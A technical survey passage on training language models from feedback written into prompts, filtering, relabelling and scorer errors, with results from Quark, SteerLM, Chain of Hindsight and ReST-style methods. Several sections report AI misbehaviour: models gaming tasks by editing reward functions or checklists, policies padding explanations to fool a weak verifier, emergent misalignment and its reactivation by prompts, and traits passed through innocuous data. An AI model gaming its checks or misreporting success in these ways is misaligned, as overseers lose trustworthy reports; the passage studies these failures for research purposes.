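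## Training on feedback written into the prompt

Like HIR, several other methods keep every output and write an evaluation of it into the input. Their evaluations are usually more detailed than HIR's two instructions, which record only whether an answer was right. Training raises $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)$, where $c$ is the evaluation, and at test time the developer puts a favourable $c$ in the prompt. As with HIR, a model that fits the training data perfectly reproduces the old policy's output distribution, reweighted by how likely each output is to receive the evaluation in the prompt.

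The evaluation can be a number, a label or text. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the total reward still to come, and SteerLM (2023) uses scores for several attributes, such as helpfulness and humour. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) uses a token for an output's rank, and *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tags each sentence or line of the training text as good or bad. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) joins two outputs with a phrase that compares them, and *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses full written critiques.

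| Method | Evaluation in the input | What the loss covers | Request at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | Reward still to come, at every step | Actions | A high total reward |
| Quark | Token for the output's reward group | Output, plus a KL penalty | Token for the top group |
| SteerLM | Scores for several attributes | Response | The scores the developer wants |
| Conditional pretraining | "Good" or "bad" tag before each sentence or line | Text and tags | "Good" tag |
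| Chain of Hindsight | Another output and words of comparison | Outputs, without the feedback words | The word "good" |
| Feedback-conditional policy | Written critique | Response | A favourable critique |

### Asking for a return

Decision Transformer uses the GPT architecture to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Chen and colleagues trained it on a fixed record of past behaviour, written as a sequence of returns, states and actions. The return at each step is the total reward from that step to the end. At test time the developer enters a target return, and the program subtracts each reward received, so a target of 10 becomes 7 after a reward of 3. A language model needs only one target return if its output is scored once, when finished.

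To find out whether this differs from filtering, Chen and colleagues also trained networks to imitate only the part of the data with the highest returns. A score of 100 matches an expert policy on robot control and a professional player on the games:

| Training | Eight robot-control datasets | Breakout | Qbert | Pong | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 56.1 | 267.5 | 15.4 | 106.1 | 2.5 |
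| Imitate the best 10% | 56.7 | 28.5 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Imitate the best 40% | 49.4 | 108.2 | 11.8 | 72.7 | 1.6 |
| Imitate everything | 39.5 | 138.9 | 17.3 | 85.2 | 2.1 |

On robot control, where data was plentiful, conditioning on a high return did about as well as the strictest filter, as the Bayes' rule calculation predicts. For the games, the networks were trained on only 1% of a much longer record of play. Decision Transformer beat every filter on three of the four games, although its Breakout score varied widely over three runs. Imitating all the data beat the 10% filter on all four games, so the filter's main problem was probably that it left too little data. Conditioning can also learn from low-scoring play, because the network uses the same weights for every target return.

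### Quark's reward tokens

Quark applies this idea to language models and adds repeated sampling:

1. **Explore.** Sample outputs from the model with the top group's token in front of each prompt. Score them and add them to a pool, which starts with samples from the original model.
2. **Sort.** Rank the whole pool by reward, divide it into $K$ equal groups and give each group its own token $r_k$.
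3. **Learn.** Fine-tune on samples from all the groups, each with its token in the input, then return to step 1.

The loss for one sample is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,r_k) + \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t},r_k)\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. The KL penalty runs in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF, so it grows quickly if training nearly eliminates a token that the original model often used.

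Lu and colleagues' main experiment aimed to make GPT-2 less toxic. They trained on 85,000 prompts from a collection designed to provoke toxic text, with five groups and Google's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, as the scorer. They then sampled 25 continuations for each test prompt:

| Model | At least one toxic continuation | The same, on prompts for stories | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
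| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 61.0% | 11.3 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 4.8% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 1.8% | 12.5 |

(Perplexity measures how improbable a larger version of GPT-2 finds the text. Lower values suggest more fluent text. The column covers the first set of prompts.)

The same classifier supplied the reward and the test scores, so the human ratings are a better check. On the first set of prompts, raters found Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12% of comparisons and PPO's less toxic in another 12%. Lu and colleagues nevertheless describe Quark as less toxic than every baseline. Raters found Quark's text more fluent (28% to 18%) and more relevant (22% to 14%), and on the story prompts they found it less toxic (15% to 8%).

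Two further experiments gave mixed results. Quark continued negative prompts in a positive tone 46.6% of the time, compared with 43.1% for PPO, and raters also judged its text more positive. In the experiment on reducing repetition, Quark did worse than unlikelihood training, which uses a loss that directly lowers the probability of unwanted tokens. Raters gave Quark an overall score of 2.77, unlikelihood training 3.00 and the two combined 3.87.

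Lu and colleagues also tried training only on the top group, which turns Quark into a form of filtered self-training. On validation prompts, this reduced the chance of a toxic continuation from 3.5% to 1.4%, but it raised perplexity from 12.7 to 21.9 and lowered a measure of distinct word pairs from 0.79 to 0.43. Training on the lower groups therefore helped keep the text fluent and varied, even though their tokens aren't used at test time.

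Another version, trained on the top group without any tokens, produced a toxic continuation 14.6% of the time. A token that never changes carries no information about quality, so some other difference in training must explain most of the gap between the two filtered versions. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about filtering in general.

### Attribute scores and tags during pretraining

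A helpful but dull response and a funny but useless one can receive the same overall score, so SteerLM gives the model a separate score for each attribute. In the method *HelpSteer* (2023) describes, one network learns to predict human ratings of several attributes and then labels a dataset of responses. The developer fine-tunes a base model to produce each response from its prompt and scores. In the paper's experiments, a 13-billion-parameter network predicted nine attributes, and the base model had 70 billion parameters.

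SteerLM relies less on the model's own outputs than Quark does. Its training responses come from existing datasets, with an optional round of sampling at the end, according to *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024). In that paper's implementation, SteerLM drifted far from the supervised model and produced text with very high perplexity. The paper proposes a competing method, which is a reason for caution about this result, but such drift is plausible because SteerLM trains on text that the model didn't write.

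*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that SteerLM's training never checks whether the model's responses have the requested scores. SteerLM 2.0 adds a stage that does so. It samples several responses from the trained SteerLM model and uses a KL loss to move the policy towards the distribution implied by the attribute predictor. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response $y$ under that distribution is proportional to $P(a\mid x,y)\,\pi(y\mid x)$, where $a$ is the set of requested scores.

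Korbak and colleagues introduced labels earlier, during pretraining. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. A scorer rated each sentence for toxicity or personal information, or each line of code for breaches of a style guide, and a threshold turned the rating into a "good" or "bad" tag. The loss included the tags, so the models also learned to generate them. According to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), the team therefore set the probability of the "bad" tag to zero during sampling.

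The tags reduced the average toxicity score of the model's samples from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering the training documents was also effective, and gave the best results on code style. However, on two of the three tasks it moved the model further from GPT-3's distribution of text than tagging did, a shift that Korbak and colleagues treat as a loss of general ability. Filtering did better than tagging on a test of whether generated code works, where it matched ordinary pretraining at 100 attempts per problem.

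Labelling from the start was also better than labelling later. On personal information, the model with tags throughout pretraining scored 0.0013, where lower is better. A model that received feedback only in the second half of training scored 0.0018, and one that received it only in the last tenth scored 0.0023. None of these models was safe against deliberate attack. The harmfulness of their responses kept rising throughout ten rounds of searching for adversarial prompts.

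More recent work uses conditioning signals that are more complex than two tags. *Steerable by Design* (2026) takes its training signals from the reply itself. At test time, the developer computes a signal from examples or a description of the desired concept. One of the paper's baselines is a SteerLM-style list of attributes.

### Two outputs and a comparison

Chain of Hindsight shows the model one output while it learns to write another. For the earlier pencil problem, a training text might contain the question, then "A bad answer is £10, a good answer is £8". The loss skips feedback phrases such as "A bad answer is", so the model doesn't learn to write them. Because the two outputs are often similar, the model could lower its loss by copying the previous one. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues hide up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random. They also add ordinary pretraining text to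 preserve the model's general ability.

Liu and colleagues trained on three existing collections of human comparisons, using GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model from the STaR experiments, and another model family, OPT. The outputs came from other models, so this experiment tests learning from comparisons rather than self-training. They then hired 75 people to compare Chain of Hindsight with each baseline:

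| Baseline | Summaries: baseline preferred | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight preferred | Dialogue: baseline preferred | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 19.9% | 57.5% | 15.2% | 49.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the good outputs | 28.2% | 44.0% | 19.1% | 39.4% |
| One output with a feedback label | 29.6% | 42.3% | 22.1% | 36.8% |
| RLHF with PPO | 30.8% | 45.3% | 23.4% | 36.9% |

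(The remaining comparisons were ties. Each figure averages several criteria, such as accuracy and coherence for summaries.)

Chain of Hindsight won every comparison, but its lead over RLHF is hard to interpret. On summaries, it beat RLHF with PPO by 14.5 points and training with a single feedback label by 12.7 points. PPO did no better against Chain of Hindsight than the much simpler single-label baseline, even though Liu and colleagues had tuned PPO. This suggests that PPO gained little from the reward model in their set-up.

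Detailed verbal feedback worked little better than simpler feedback. When people compared summaries from models trained on each, they called 74.3% of pairs a tie, preferred the model trained on detailed feedback in 15.1%, and preferred the other in 10.6%. The detailed feedback came from templates filled in according to the ratings, so it added little information to them. The method also did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning on the smallest models, which may be less able to relate the feedback to the outputs.

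### Requesting better outputs than the data contains

A developer usually wants the model to improve on its training data, so the natural request is for a higher score than any example achieved. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula that shows why this is a problem. Let $\beta(a\mid x)$ be the probability that the old policy takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $f$ be the probability density of the return that follows. A model that conditions perfectly on a return $R$ takes action $a$ with probability

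$$\beta_R(a\mid x) = \frac{f(R\mid x,a)}{f(R\mid x)}\,\beta(a\mid x)$$

If no past behaviour could have led to $R$, both densities are zero and the formula is undefined. A trained network will still produce an action, but which one depends on how it generalises from lower returns.

Chen and colleagues varied the return they requested from Decision Transformer and found that the achieved return followed it closely on several tasks. On some games, including Seaquest, the model could exceed the highest return in its data. But they say this happens only sometimes, so a developer can't rely on it. When luck affects the score, even a return that appears in the data may be due more to luck than to good actions.

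Quark's top token refers to a rank, so some outputs always carry it and the request is never impossible. Suppose the model fits the pool perfectly for one prompt, and the developer requests the top fifth and draws as many new samples as the pool already holds. All the new samples fall within the range of the old top fifth. The top fifth of the merged pool is then the best third of the samples in that range, which corresponds to the top 6.7% of the original model's outputs, so the same token now refers to better text.

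New samples help in practice too. GPT-2 produced a toxic continuation for 52.0% of test prompts. When Lu and colleagues drew all of Quark's samples from the original model and then requested the top token, the rate on validation prompts was 18.3%. It was 3.5% when they kept sampling from the updated model under the top token. Labelling the original samples and requesting the best label therefore account for most of the drop, and repeated sampling removed most of the remaining toxicity. Sampling under random tokens instead of the top one gave much more toxic text.

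### Critiques in ordinary language

Written critiques also let a developer request a combination of qualities that no training example had. If one response received the critique "correct but wordy" and another "concise but wrong", the developer can still ask for a response that is both correct and concise. Luo and colleagues compare this with image generators, which can draw a banana surfing on the ocean by combining things from different captions.

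They call the resulting model a feedback-conditional policy. They began with Qwen2.5 7B, a base model, and used GPT-5-nano to write the critiques. In the offline stage, the policy learned to produce each response from the question and its critique. In the online stage, they repeatedly sampled under a favourable critique, obtained a fresh critique of each response, and trained on the response with its new critique:

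| Training | Average on five mathematics benchmarks | Average on three general reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Critiques, offline stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO from the base model | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Critiques, offline and online stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

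Without new samples, critiques did slightly worse than filtering. The online stage closed the gap with GRPO, and the reason is easier to see in a simplified case where the same critique $c^+$ can recur word for word. Responses sampled under $c^+$ keep this label only if they receive it again. At the first training step of a round, the expected gradient for $c^+$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c^+)}\big[P(c^+\mid x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c^+)\big]$$

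This is a policy gradient whose reward is the probability of receiving the requested critique. Training on the other critiques adds further gradients, and because real critiques rarely repeat exactly, the model must also generalize across similar ones. If every response received $c^+$, the expected gradient would be zero, so the online stage depends on differences between the requested critique and those received.

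Luo and colleagues used a verifier, scalar scores and filtering in their procedure, although they say their method matches strong baselines without them. In the offline stage, they dropped questions whose eight sampled responses were all right or all wrong, then chose one right and one wrong response for each remaining question. They used GPT-5-nano's numerical scores to choose the favourable critiques. GRPO also used GPT-5-nano's scores as its reward, although a verifier could have checked the mathematical answers. The experiment therefore shows that critiques can compete with scores from the same judge, but not that they can replace a verifier.

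The 0.3-point lead over GRPO in mathematics is also small compared with the effect of training settings. Taking four gradient steps per round of sampling instead of one raised the critique method's average from 35.3% to 38.7%. Late in training, GPT-5-nano gave the critique-trained model lower scores than the GRPO model, even though their accuracy was similar. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method avoids reward hacking, but it may only mean that the method optimises those scores less directly.

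The trained model responded to the critique in its prompt. On one set of competition problems, it scored 68.5% with a fully favourable critique and 17.1% with a fully unfavourable one, while the untrained base model scored 63.8%. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, written judgments did almost nothing to prevent bad examples from damaging the chat model. The two experiments differ in several ways. For example, Luo and colleagues trained on the model's own responses.

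A model that has learned to condition on unfavourable labels can also produce bad outputs on request. Lu and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete Quark's low-reward tokens before releasing the model. A developer cannot do the same with critiques written in ordinary words.

Critiques can also reinforce the wrong trait. When the favourable critiques praised conciseness, responses became shorter in every round, because short responses earned praise and training on that praise made later responses shorter still. Removing critiques about length stopped this. Precise critiques worked slightly better than casual ones. Training on feedback in the style of an ordinary user gave an average mathematics score of 32.8%, 2.5 points lower than training on feedback in the style of a professional reviewer.

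All these models need a favourable label at test time. Feedback self-distillation removes that need by using the model as its own teacher. A copy of the model sees the question $x$ and feedback $c$ on an attempt, and the model learns to match the copy's next-token probabilities without seeing the feedback:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

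If the feedback "twelve pencils fill four packs, not five" raises the teacher's probability of writing "four" from 0.2 to 0.9, the model learns to raise its own probability towards 0.9 without seeing the feedback. The model learns nothing from feedback that doesn't change the teacher's predictions. AgentHER's relabelled runs need no special label, because each new goal has the same form as any other task.

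### Asking for unwanted behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting uses truthful labels for almost the opposite purpose. When training data contains an unwanted behaviour, the developer adds an instruction to produce it to the training prompts. The developer then omits the instruction at test time, hoping that the model will no longer show the behaviour.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests this on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. During training, the system prompt was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". After training, the model showed no emergent misalignment when the system prompt was empty or described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

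The supervised loss may explain this. Suppose the model gives a token of insecure code a probability of 0.05 under an ordinary prompt and 0.5 under a prompt that describes the code as malicious. The token's loss is 3.0 under the first prompt and 0.69 under the second. Because the second prompt already makes the insecure code much more likely, training on it is less likely to make the model worse in general. The behaviour the model does learn can also depend on the prompt being present.

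The suppressed behaviour is easy to bring back. The prompt "You are evil" made the inoculated model misaligned again, but an ordinary model might also misbehave if told that it was evil, so this result alone is weak evidence of what training changed. The prompts about code are better evidence. "You write insecure code" brought back some of the misalignment, and so did "You write secure code", although it asks for the opposite of the training data. The model seems to have linked the behaviour to prompts that resemble its training context, even if they only mention writing code. A developer who inoculates a model therefore can't assume that the behaviour will stay suppressed under harmless instructions, especially if users can write their own system prompts.

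## What the methods assume about the quality of the model's own outputs

The results of filtering and relabelling depend on the quality of the model's samples and of the scorer's verdicts about them. The two methods rely on different assumptions:

| Assumption | Filtering | Relabelling | Sign of a violation | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The samples for a prompt include a good one | Yes | Less so, if the labels describe the output | Prompts with no accepted samples | More samples, search, reflection |
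| The scorer's verdicts are right | Yes, above all on hard prompts | Yes, on hard and easy prompts | Scores rise but separate checks don't | A second check, scoring of single steps |
| Good results come from good choices, not luck | Yes | Yes | The same approach fails on further attempts | Averages over several attempts |
| The new instruction is true and the model responds to it | No | Yes | Outputs hardly change with the instruction | Checks on labels, tests under each instruction |
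| Accepted outputs carry no unwanted traits | Yes | Yes | Changes in behaviour that the scorer doesn't measure | The same prompt for sampling and training, separate tests |

### At least one good sample

If a model gives a good output to a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ samples include at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each sample independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 15% with 16 samples and 85% with 192. A 95% chance requires about $3/p$ samples, which is 300 at $p = 0.01$ and 3,000 at $p = 0.001$.

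A model may be able to solve a prompt even if none of its samples were good. Singh and colleagues drew 32 solutions for each mathematics problem, and a problem that the model solves 9% of the time still has a 5% chance of yielding no correct solution in 32 attempts. A developer can easily detect the violation by counting the prompts without accepted samples, but not by checking the average score of the kept data, which excludes those prompts.

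Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a policy-gradient experiment in which a model explained decisions by citing the features behind them. When only the outcome was rewarded, 137 of 150 training steps gave no learning signal, and the true reward drifted from 0.731 to 0.714.

When every sample fails, filtering leaves no data to train on, and HIR's "wrong answer" labels give the model very little information unless the question has only a few possible answers.

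Descriptive labels can do more, because a failure at one task may be a success at an easier one. Suppose an instruction contains two constraints, and the model meets each independently with probability 0.1. It meets both 1% of the time, so 16 samples have a 15% chance of including a full success. But they have a 97% chance of including an output that meets at least one constraint, and relabelling can turn that output into a correct example of a shorter instruction. If training on such examples raises each probability to 0.3, the model meets both constraints 9% of the time, and the chance of a full success in 16 samples rises to 78%. This works only if the model applies what it learned from the shorter instructions to the full one.

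### Search and reflection

Sampling whole answers is an inefficient way to find a rare good one, since an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, use a tree search instead. The policy proposes several next steps for a partial solution, a second network called a value model scores each of them, and the search extends the most promising ones. Each round of their method, ReST-MCTS\*, has four steps:

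1. Search for solutions to every problem, and keep those with the right final answer.
2. Fine-tune the policy on the kept solutions.
3. Label the steps in the search tree. A step counts as correct if at least one path from it reaches the right answer.
4. Train the value model on these labels, then return to step 1.

The value of a partial solution after $k$ steps is

$$v_k = \max\left(v_{k-1} + \frac{1-v_{k-1}}{m_k+1}\,(1-2r_k),\; 0\right)$$

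with $v_0 = 0$. Here $m_k$ is the number of steps still needed, and $r_k$ is 0 for a correct step and 1 for a wrong one. A solution with three correct steps has values of 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If the second step is wrong, the solution is no closer to the answer, so $m_2$ stays at 2 and the value drops to 0.11. The search then has reason to try another branch.

Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues trained three models for two rounds on mathematics problems and compared the results with ReST-EM:

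| Model | Three-test average: untrained | ReST-EM | ReST-MCTS\* | MATH only: untrained | ReST-EM | ReST-MCTS\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 24.8% | 26.8% | 29.0% | 20.8% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned for mathematics | 22.3% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 29.3% | 23.9% | 24.4% |
| SciGLM 6B | 33.6% | 33.3% | 35.9% | 25.2% | 25.9% | 23.9% |

The search method has the best average for all three models, but the evidence for it is weaker than the averages suggest. On MATH, the test closest to the training problems, it beat ReST-EM by less than a point on two models and lost by 2 points on the third. Most of its lead comes from two small tests outside the training set. One of them, GPQA Diamond, has 198 science questions, so a single answer changes the score by about half a point. LLaMA 3 reached an average of 29.0% without training when its prompt contained a few worked examples.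 The ReST-EM runs also continued training the previous round's model, whereas Singh and colleagues restart from the base model every round.

There is better evidence that the search finds good answers. On the MATH test set, the search scored 48.5% after further rounds of training the value model, compared with 42.5% for taking the most common of many sampled answers. Both methods generated the same amount of text.

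*Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tackles the same problem by repairing failed attempts. A language agent samples three attempts at each task. When one fails, a second model, the reflector, writes a corrected version using the task, the failed attempt and feedback from the environment, such as code test results. The corrected version enters the training set only if it passes the scorer. The team first trains the reflector on pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same task. The agent does not use the reflector at test time.

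| Task | Untrained | Filtered self-training | With reflection | Training tasks solved by sampling | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 20.0% | 27.6% | 29.6% | 37.1% | 50.8% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) | 8.9% | 37.3% | 51.4% | 11.2% | 48.0% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 48.6% | 54.5% | 56.4% | 66.9% | 77.3% |

Reflection helped most on ALFWorld, where sampling alone had solved the fewest training tasks. The 14-point gain there is 19 of the 134 test tasks, and the 2-point gain on HotpotQA is 10 of 500 questions. Dou and colleagues also tried up to six samples per HotpotQA question without reflection. The extra samples solved more training questions, but fewer than reflection did, and test accuracy levelled off.

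The feedback shows the reflector that an attempt failed, and sometimes why, but unlike STaR's hint, it need not reveal the right answer. Reflection still gives the model another chance to find an output that merely passes the scorer. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) reports that GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models can start gaming their task through repeated reflection, without any training, for example by editing a reward function or altering a checklist to look more successful. Dou and colleagues allow only one reflection per attempt for efficiency, but that limit may also reduce this risk.

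### The share of accepted samples that are good

A scorer makes two kinds of mistake. Let $g$ be the share of the model's samples that are truly good, $f$ the share of bad samples that the scorer accepts, and $a$ the share of good samples that it accepts. The share of accepted samples that are good, called the precision, is then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{a\,g}{a\,g + f\,(1-g)}$$

With $f = 0.05$ and no missed successes ($a = 1$), the same scorer gives very different results on easy and hard prompts:

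| Truly good samples | Samples the scorer accepts | Accepted samples that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.5% | 99% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 95% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 83% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 51% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 17% |

Drawing more samples improves coverage but not precision. If 1% of samples are good and the scorer accepts about 6%, a set of 16 has a 63% chance of including an accepted sample but only a 15% chance of including a good one. A prompt can therefore look solved when every accepted sample is bad.

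This also makes it riskier to give hard prompts more weight. If a developer draws 192 samples for each of two prompts, with true success rates of 90% and 5%, and keeps everything this scorer accepts, about 5% of the training set is bad. Keeping at most ten accepted samples per prompt stops the easy prompt from dominating but raises the bad share to about 25%, because half of the training set now comes from the hard prompt.

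If the model fits the accepted samples perfectly, its true success rate equals the precision. On the prompt with a 5% success rate, the true rate rises to 51%, while the rate measured by the scorer rises from 10% to 100%. The score exaggerates the improvement, and further rounds with the same scorer can't correct this.

For verifiers that check only the final answer, the main false positive is a right answer with wrong reasoning. This is especially common on multiple-choice questions, where a model that guesses among five options is right 20% of the time. If the model reasons soundly on 30% of its attempts and guesses on the rest, only 68% of its correct answers come from sound reasoning. A lucky guess is much less likely when the answer is a number or a program, though two mistakes can cancel out.

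Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues say that language models often reach right answers through wrong or useless steps, but they don't measure how often this happens in their own data. Their step labels can be wrong in a similar way, because a wrong step counts as correct if a later mistake or correction leads back to the right answer. Singh and colleagues also give no rate for the false positives that rationalisation produced in their early tests, but the precision formula may explain why there were so many. A model that has seen the answer can copy it at the end of any reasoning, so $f$ may rise from a few per cent to nearly 1. If 5% of attempts had sound reasoning and $f$ were 0.9, about 6% of the accepted solutions would be sound.

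*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a LessWrong post about an experiment described below, allows a rough estimate of the rate of a different kind of false positive. A language model judged whether programs cheated on their tests, and a manual check found two or three cheats among the roughly 150 programs it had passed. Since 28% of the original programs cheated, this implies a false positive rate of about 4% or 5%, ignoring differences between problems. One small dataset can't establish a typical rate, but it shows that the 5% in the table is realistic.

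False positives also become more common as a policy adapts to its scorer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, training against an exact check of the explanation raised the true reward from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. With a weaker verifier that checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, the policy learned to add unnecessary features. In one late example, it cited eight when three were enough. The explanations were no longer than usual, so the padding could not be detected from their length.

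A developer can't find such errors by studying the training run alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes this argument about reinforcement learning with a verifier, and it also applies to filtering. If the verifier accepts answers A and B but only one is correct, the run would be identical whichever one was correct, because training uses only the verifier's verdicts. No analysis of the samples' probabilities, the gradients or the rewards can therefore identify the correct answer. The developer needs outside information, such as a person's reading of the solutions or a second verifier.

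A second check can greatly improve precision if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Two checks that each accept 5% of bad samples would together accept 0.25%, which raises precision from 51% to 95% when the success rate is 5%. The Python check on calculations in rejection-sampling fine-tuning is an example. Two language models that both accept bad samples written in confident prose would help much less.

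The errors of a learned reward model matter more as selection gets stricter. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this by training reward models on the preferences of another scorer, which stands in for the true reward. As the number of samples grew, the true reward of the top-scoring sample sometimes rose and then fell, and sometimes fell from the start. Noise in the preference labels made this worse. A softer selection rule, which doesn't always take the top sample, could reach the same peak and then stay nearly level, but only with a well-chosen setting. RAFT trains on the top-scoring sample, so a larger $K$ can make its training data worse even while the measured reward rises.

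### Skill and luck

Filtering by an accurate score can still favour a worse method if the score depends partly on chance. Suppose an agent has a careful method that always scores 0.8 and a gamble that scores 1.0 one time in five and 0 otherwise. It uses each half the time, for an average of 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 keeps all the careful attempts and the lucky gambles. A model that fits this data uses the careful method 83% of the time and averages 0.70. A threshold of 0.9 keeps only the lucky gambles, so the model gambles every time and averages 0.20.

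Asking a model like Decision Transformer for a return of 1.0 has the same effect, because only gambles ever led to that return. Brandfonbrener et al. and Paster et al. both analysed this weakness of conditioning on outcomes in 2022. The danger is smaller with pass-or-fail rewards, because Russo proved that exact filtering cannot lower the success rate.

In this example chance acts after the model has made its choice. That can't happen when a reward model gives each finished text a fixed score, but it can when the result also depends on something else, such as a search engine, a user or an inconsistent judge. Relabelling has the same problem. If an agent finds a flight for £50 because prices are unusually low that day, relabelling pairs its actions with the instruction "Find a flight for £50", as if they were a way to get that price.

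Factual questions pose a similar problem, even with a perfect answer key. A model that doesn't know a date may guess it correctly. Training on that answer teaches the model the date, but may also teach it to guess confidently on new questions, where it will usually be wrong.

Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, changed ReST to avoid training on lucky guesses. They had three copies of Gemma 2 9B answer factual questions together. One copy had no tools and passed the question to the other two. Of those, one could search Wikipedia and the other a collection of medical abstracts, and each could mark its answer as confident or uncertain. All three shared a reward for the overlap between their final answer and the known one, minus a small penalty for each search.

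Eisenstein and colleagues chose the training data for each question in four steps:

1. Run the group 32 times.
2. Sort the runs by their sequence of actions, such as "ask, search, answer", ignoring the words of the answers.
3. Find the sequence with the highest average reward, and skip the question if that average is 0.1 or less.
4. Train on the best single run with that sequence.

Suppose 20 of the runs guess without searching and four of them are right, while 12 search first and nine of them are right. If each search lowers the score by 0.02, a lucky guess scores 1.00 and a correct answer after a search scores 0.98. The best single run would therefore be a lucky guess. But guessing scores 0.20 on average and searching scores 0.73, so the model trains on a run that searched.

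The trained model searched much less than the untrained one, which searched on about 97% to 99% of questions. With the medical search tool, for example, the trained model searched on 19% of general-knowledge questions from PopQA, where that tool was mostly unhelpful, and its score for overlap with the known answers rose from 0.11 to 0.24. However, none of the main baselines used the same group with ordinary ReST selection, so the results don't show how much the averaging contributed.

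An average is also unreliable when it comes from too few runs. The published algorithm sets no minimum, so a sequence that occurs once and happens to succeed gets an average of nearly 1 and can score higher than one that succeeds reliably. A developer could require several runs of a sequence before trusting its average, but this would mean drawing more samples.

### True labels that the model can follow

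Relabelling needs the new instruction to be true, and mistakes by the scorer affect it in a way that filtering avoids. When a verifier rejects a good answer, perhaps because it expected "8" and found "£8.00", filtering merely loses an example. HIR trains the model to produce that answer when asked for a wrong one. The share of "wrong answer" labels that are false is

$$\frac{(1-a)\,g}{(1-a)\,g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

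Suppose a verifier mislabels 5% of correct answers as "wrong" and 5% of incorrect answers as "correct". If 90% of the model's answers are correct, 32% of the "wrong" labels are false, because few answers are actually wrong. If only 5% of the answers are correct, 0.3% of the "wrong" labels are false. False "wrong" labels are therefore mostly a problem on easy prompts, and false "correct" labels on hard ones.

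Descriptive labels can be false in more ways. For example, a labeller might mistakenly write an instruction to compare three prices when the agent looked at only two. One remedy is AgentHER's requirement that evidence in the run support every factual claim. Deleting a broken constraint from an instruction is safer than writing a new instruction, because it adds no claims.

Even accurate labels are useless if they don't affect the model's answers. A developer can test for this by comparing the model's accuracy when asked for a correct answer with its accuracy when asked for a wrong one. Suppose a trained model follows its instruction with probability $1-\lambda$, and otherwise answers like the old policy, with pass rate $p$. Its accuracy is $(1-\lambda)+\lambda p$ when asked for a correct answer and $\lambda p$ when asked for a wrong one, so the gap is $1-\lambda$ for any $p$. With $p = 0.2$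 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the accuracies are 60% and 10%. If the two accuracies are nearly equal, the labels have had little effect, and the developer would do better to filter out the failures.

Real models won't follow this formula exactly, but the test is easy to run because it needs only a second set of samples. Filtering doesn't need this test because all its training examples show good behaviour under the ordinary prompt.

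### Traits hidden in harmless data

A scorer can be right about every output and still miss something that the output teaches. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is an extreme case. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design and repeat it with open models:

1. Give a model, the teacher, an instruction to love cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
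2. Discard every output that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of these outputs without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In some cases the student names cats much more often than before, although its training data contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, and also with the open model Qwen2.5 7B.

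The instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. Nief and colleagues explain that Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to tokens where the teacher's prediction differs from the student's. The effect disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues left those tokens out of the training loss. Zur and colleagues hypothesize that raising the probability of one token unavoidably raises the probability of some unrelated tokens, so a preference for certain numbers can also produce a preference for an animal.

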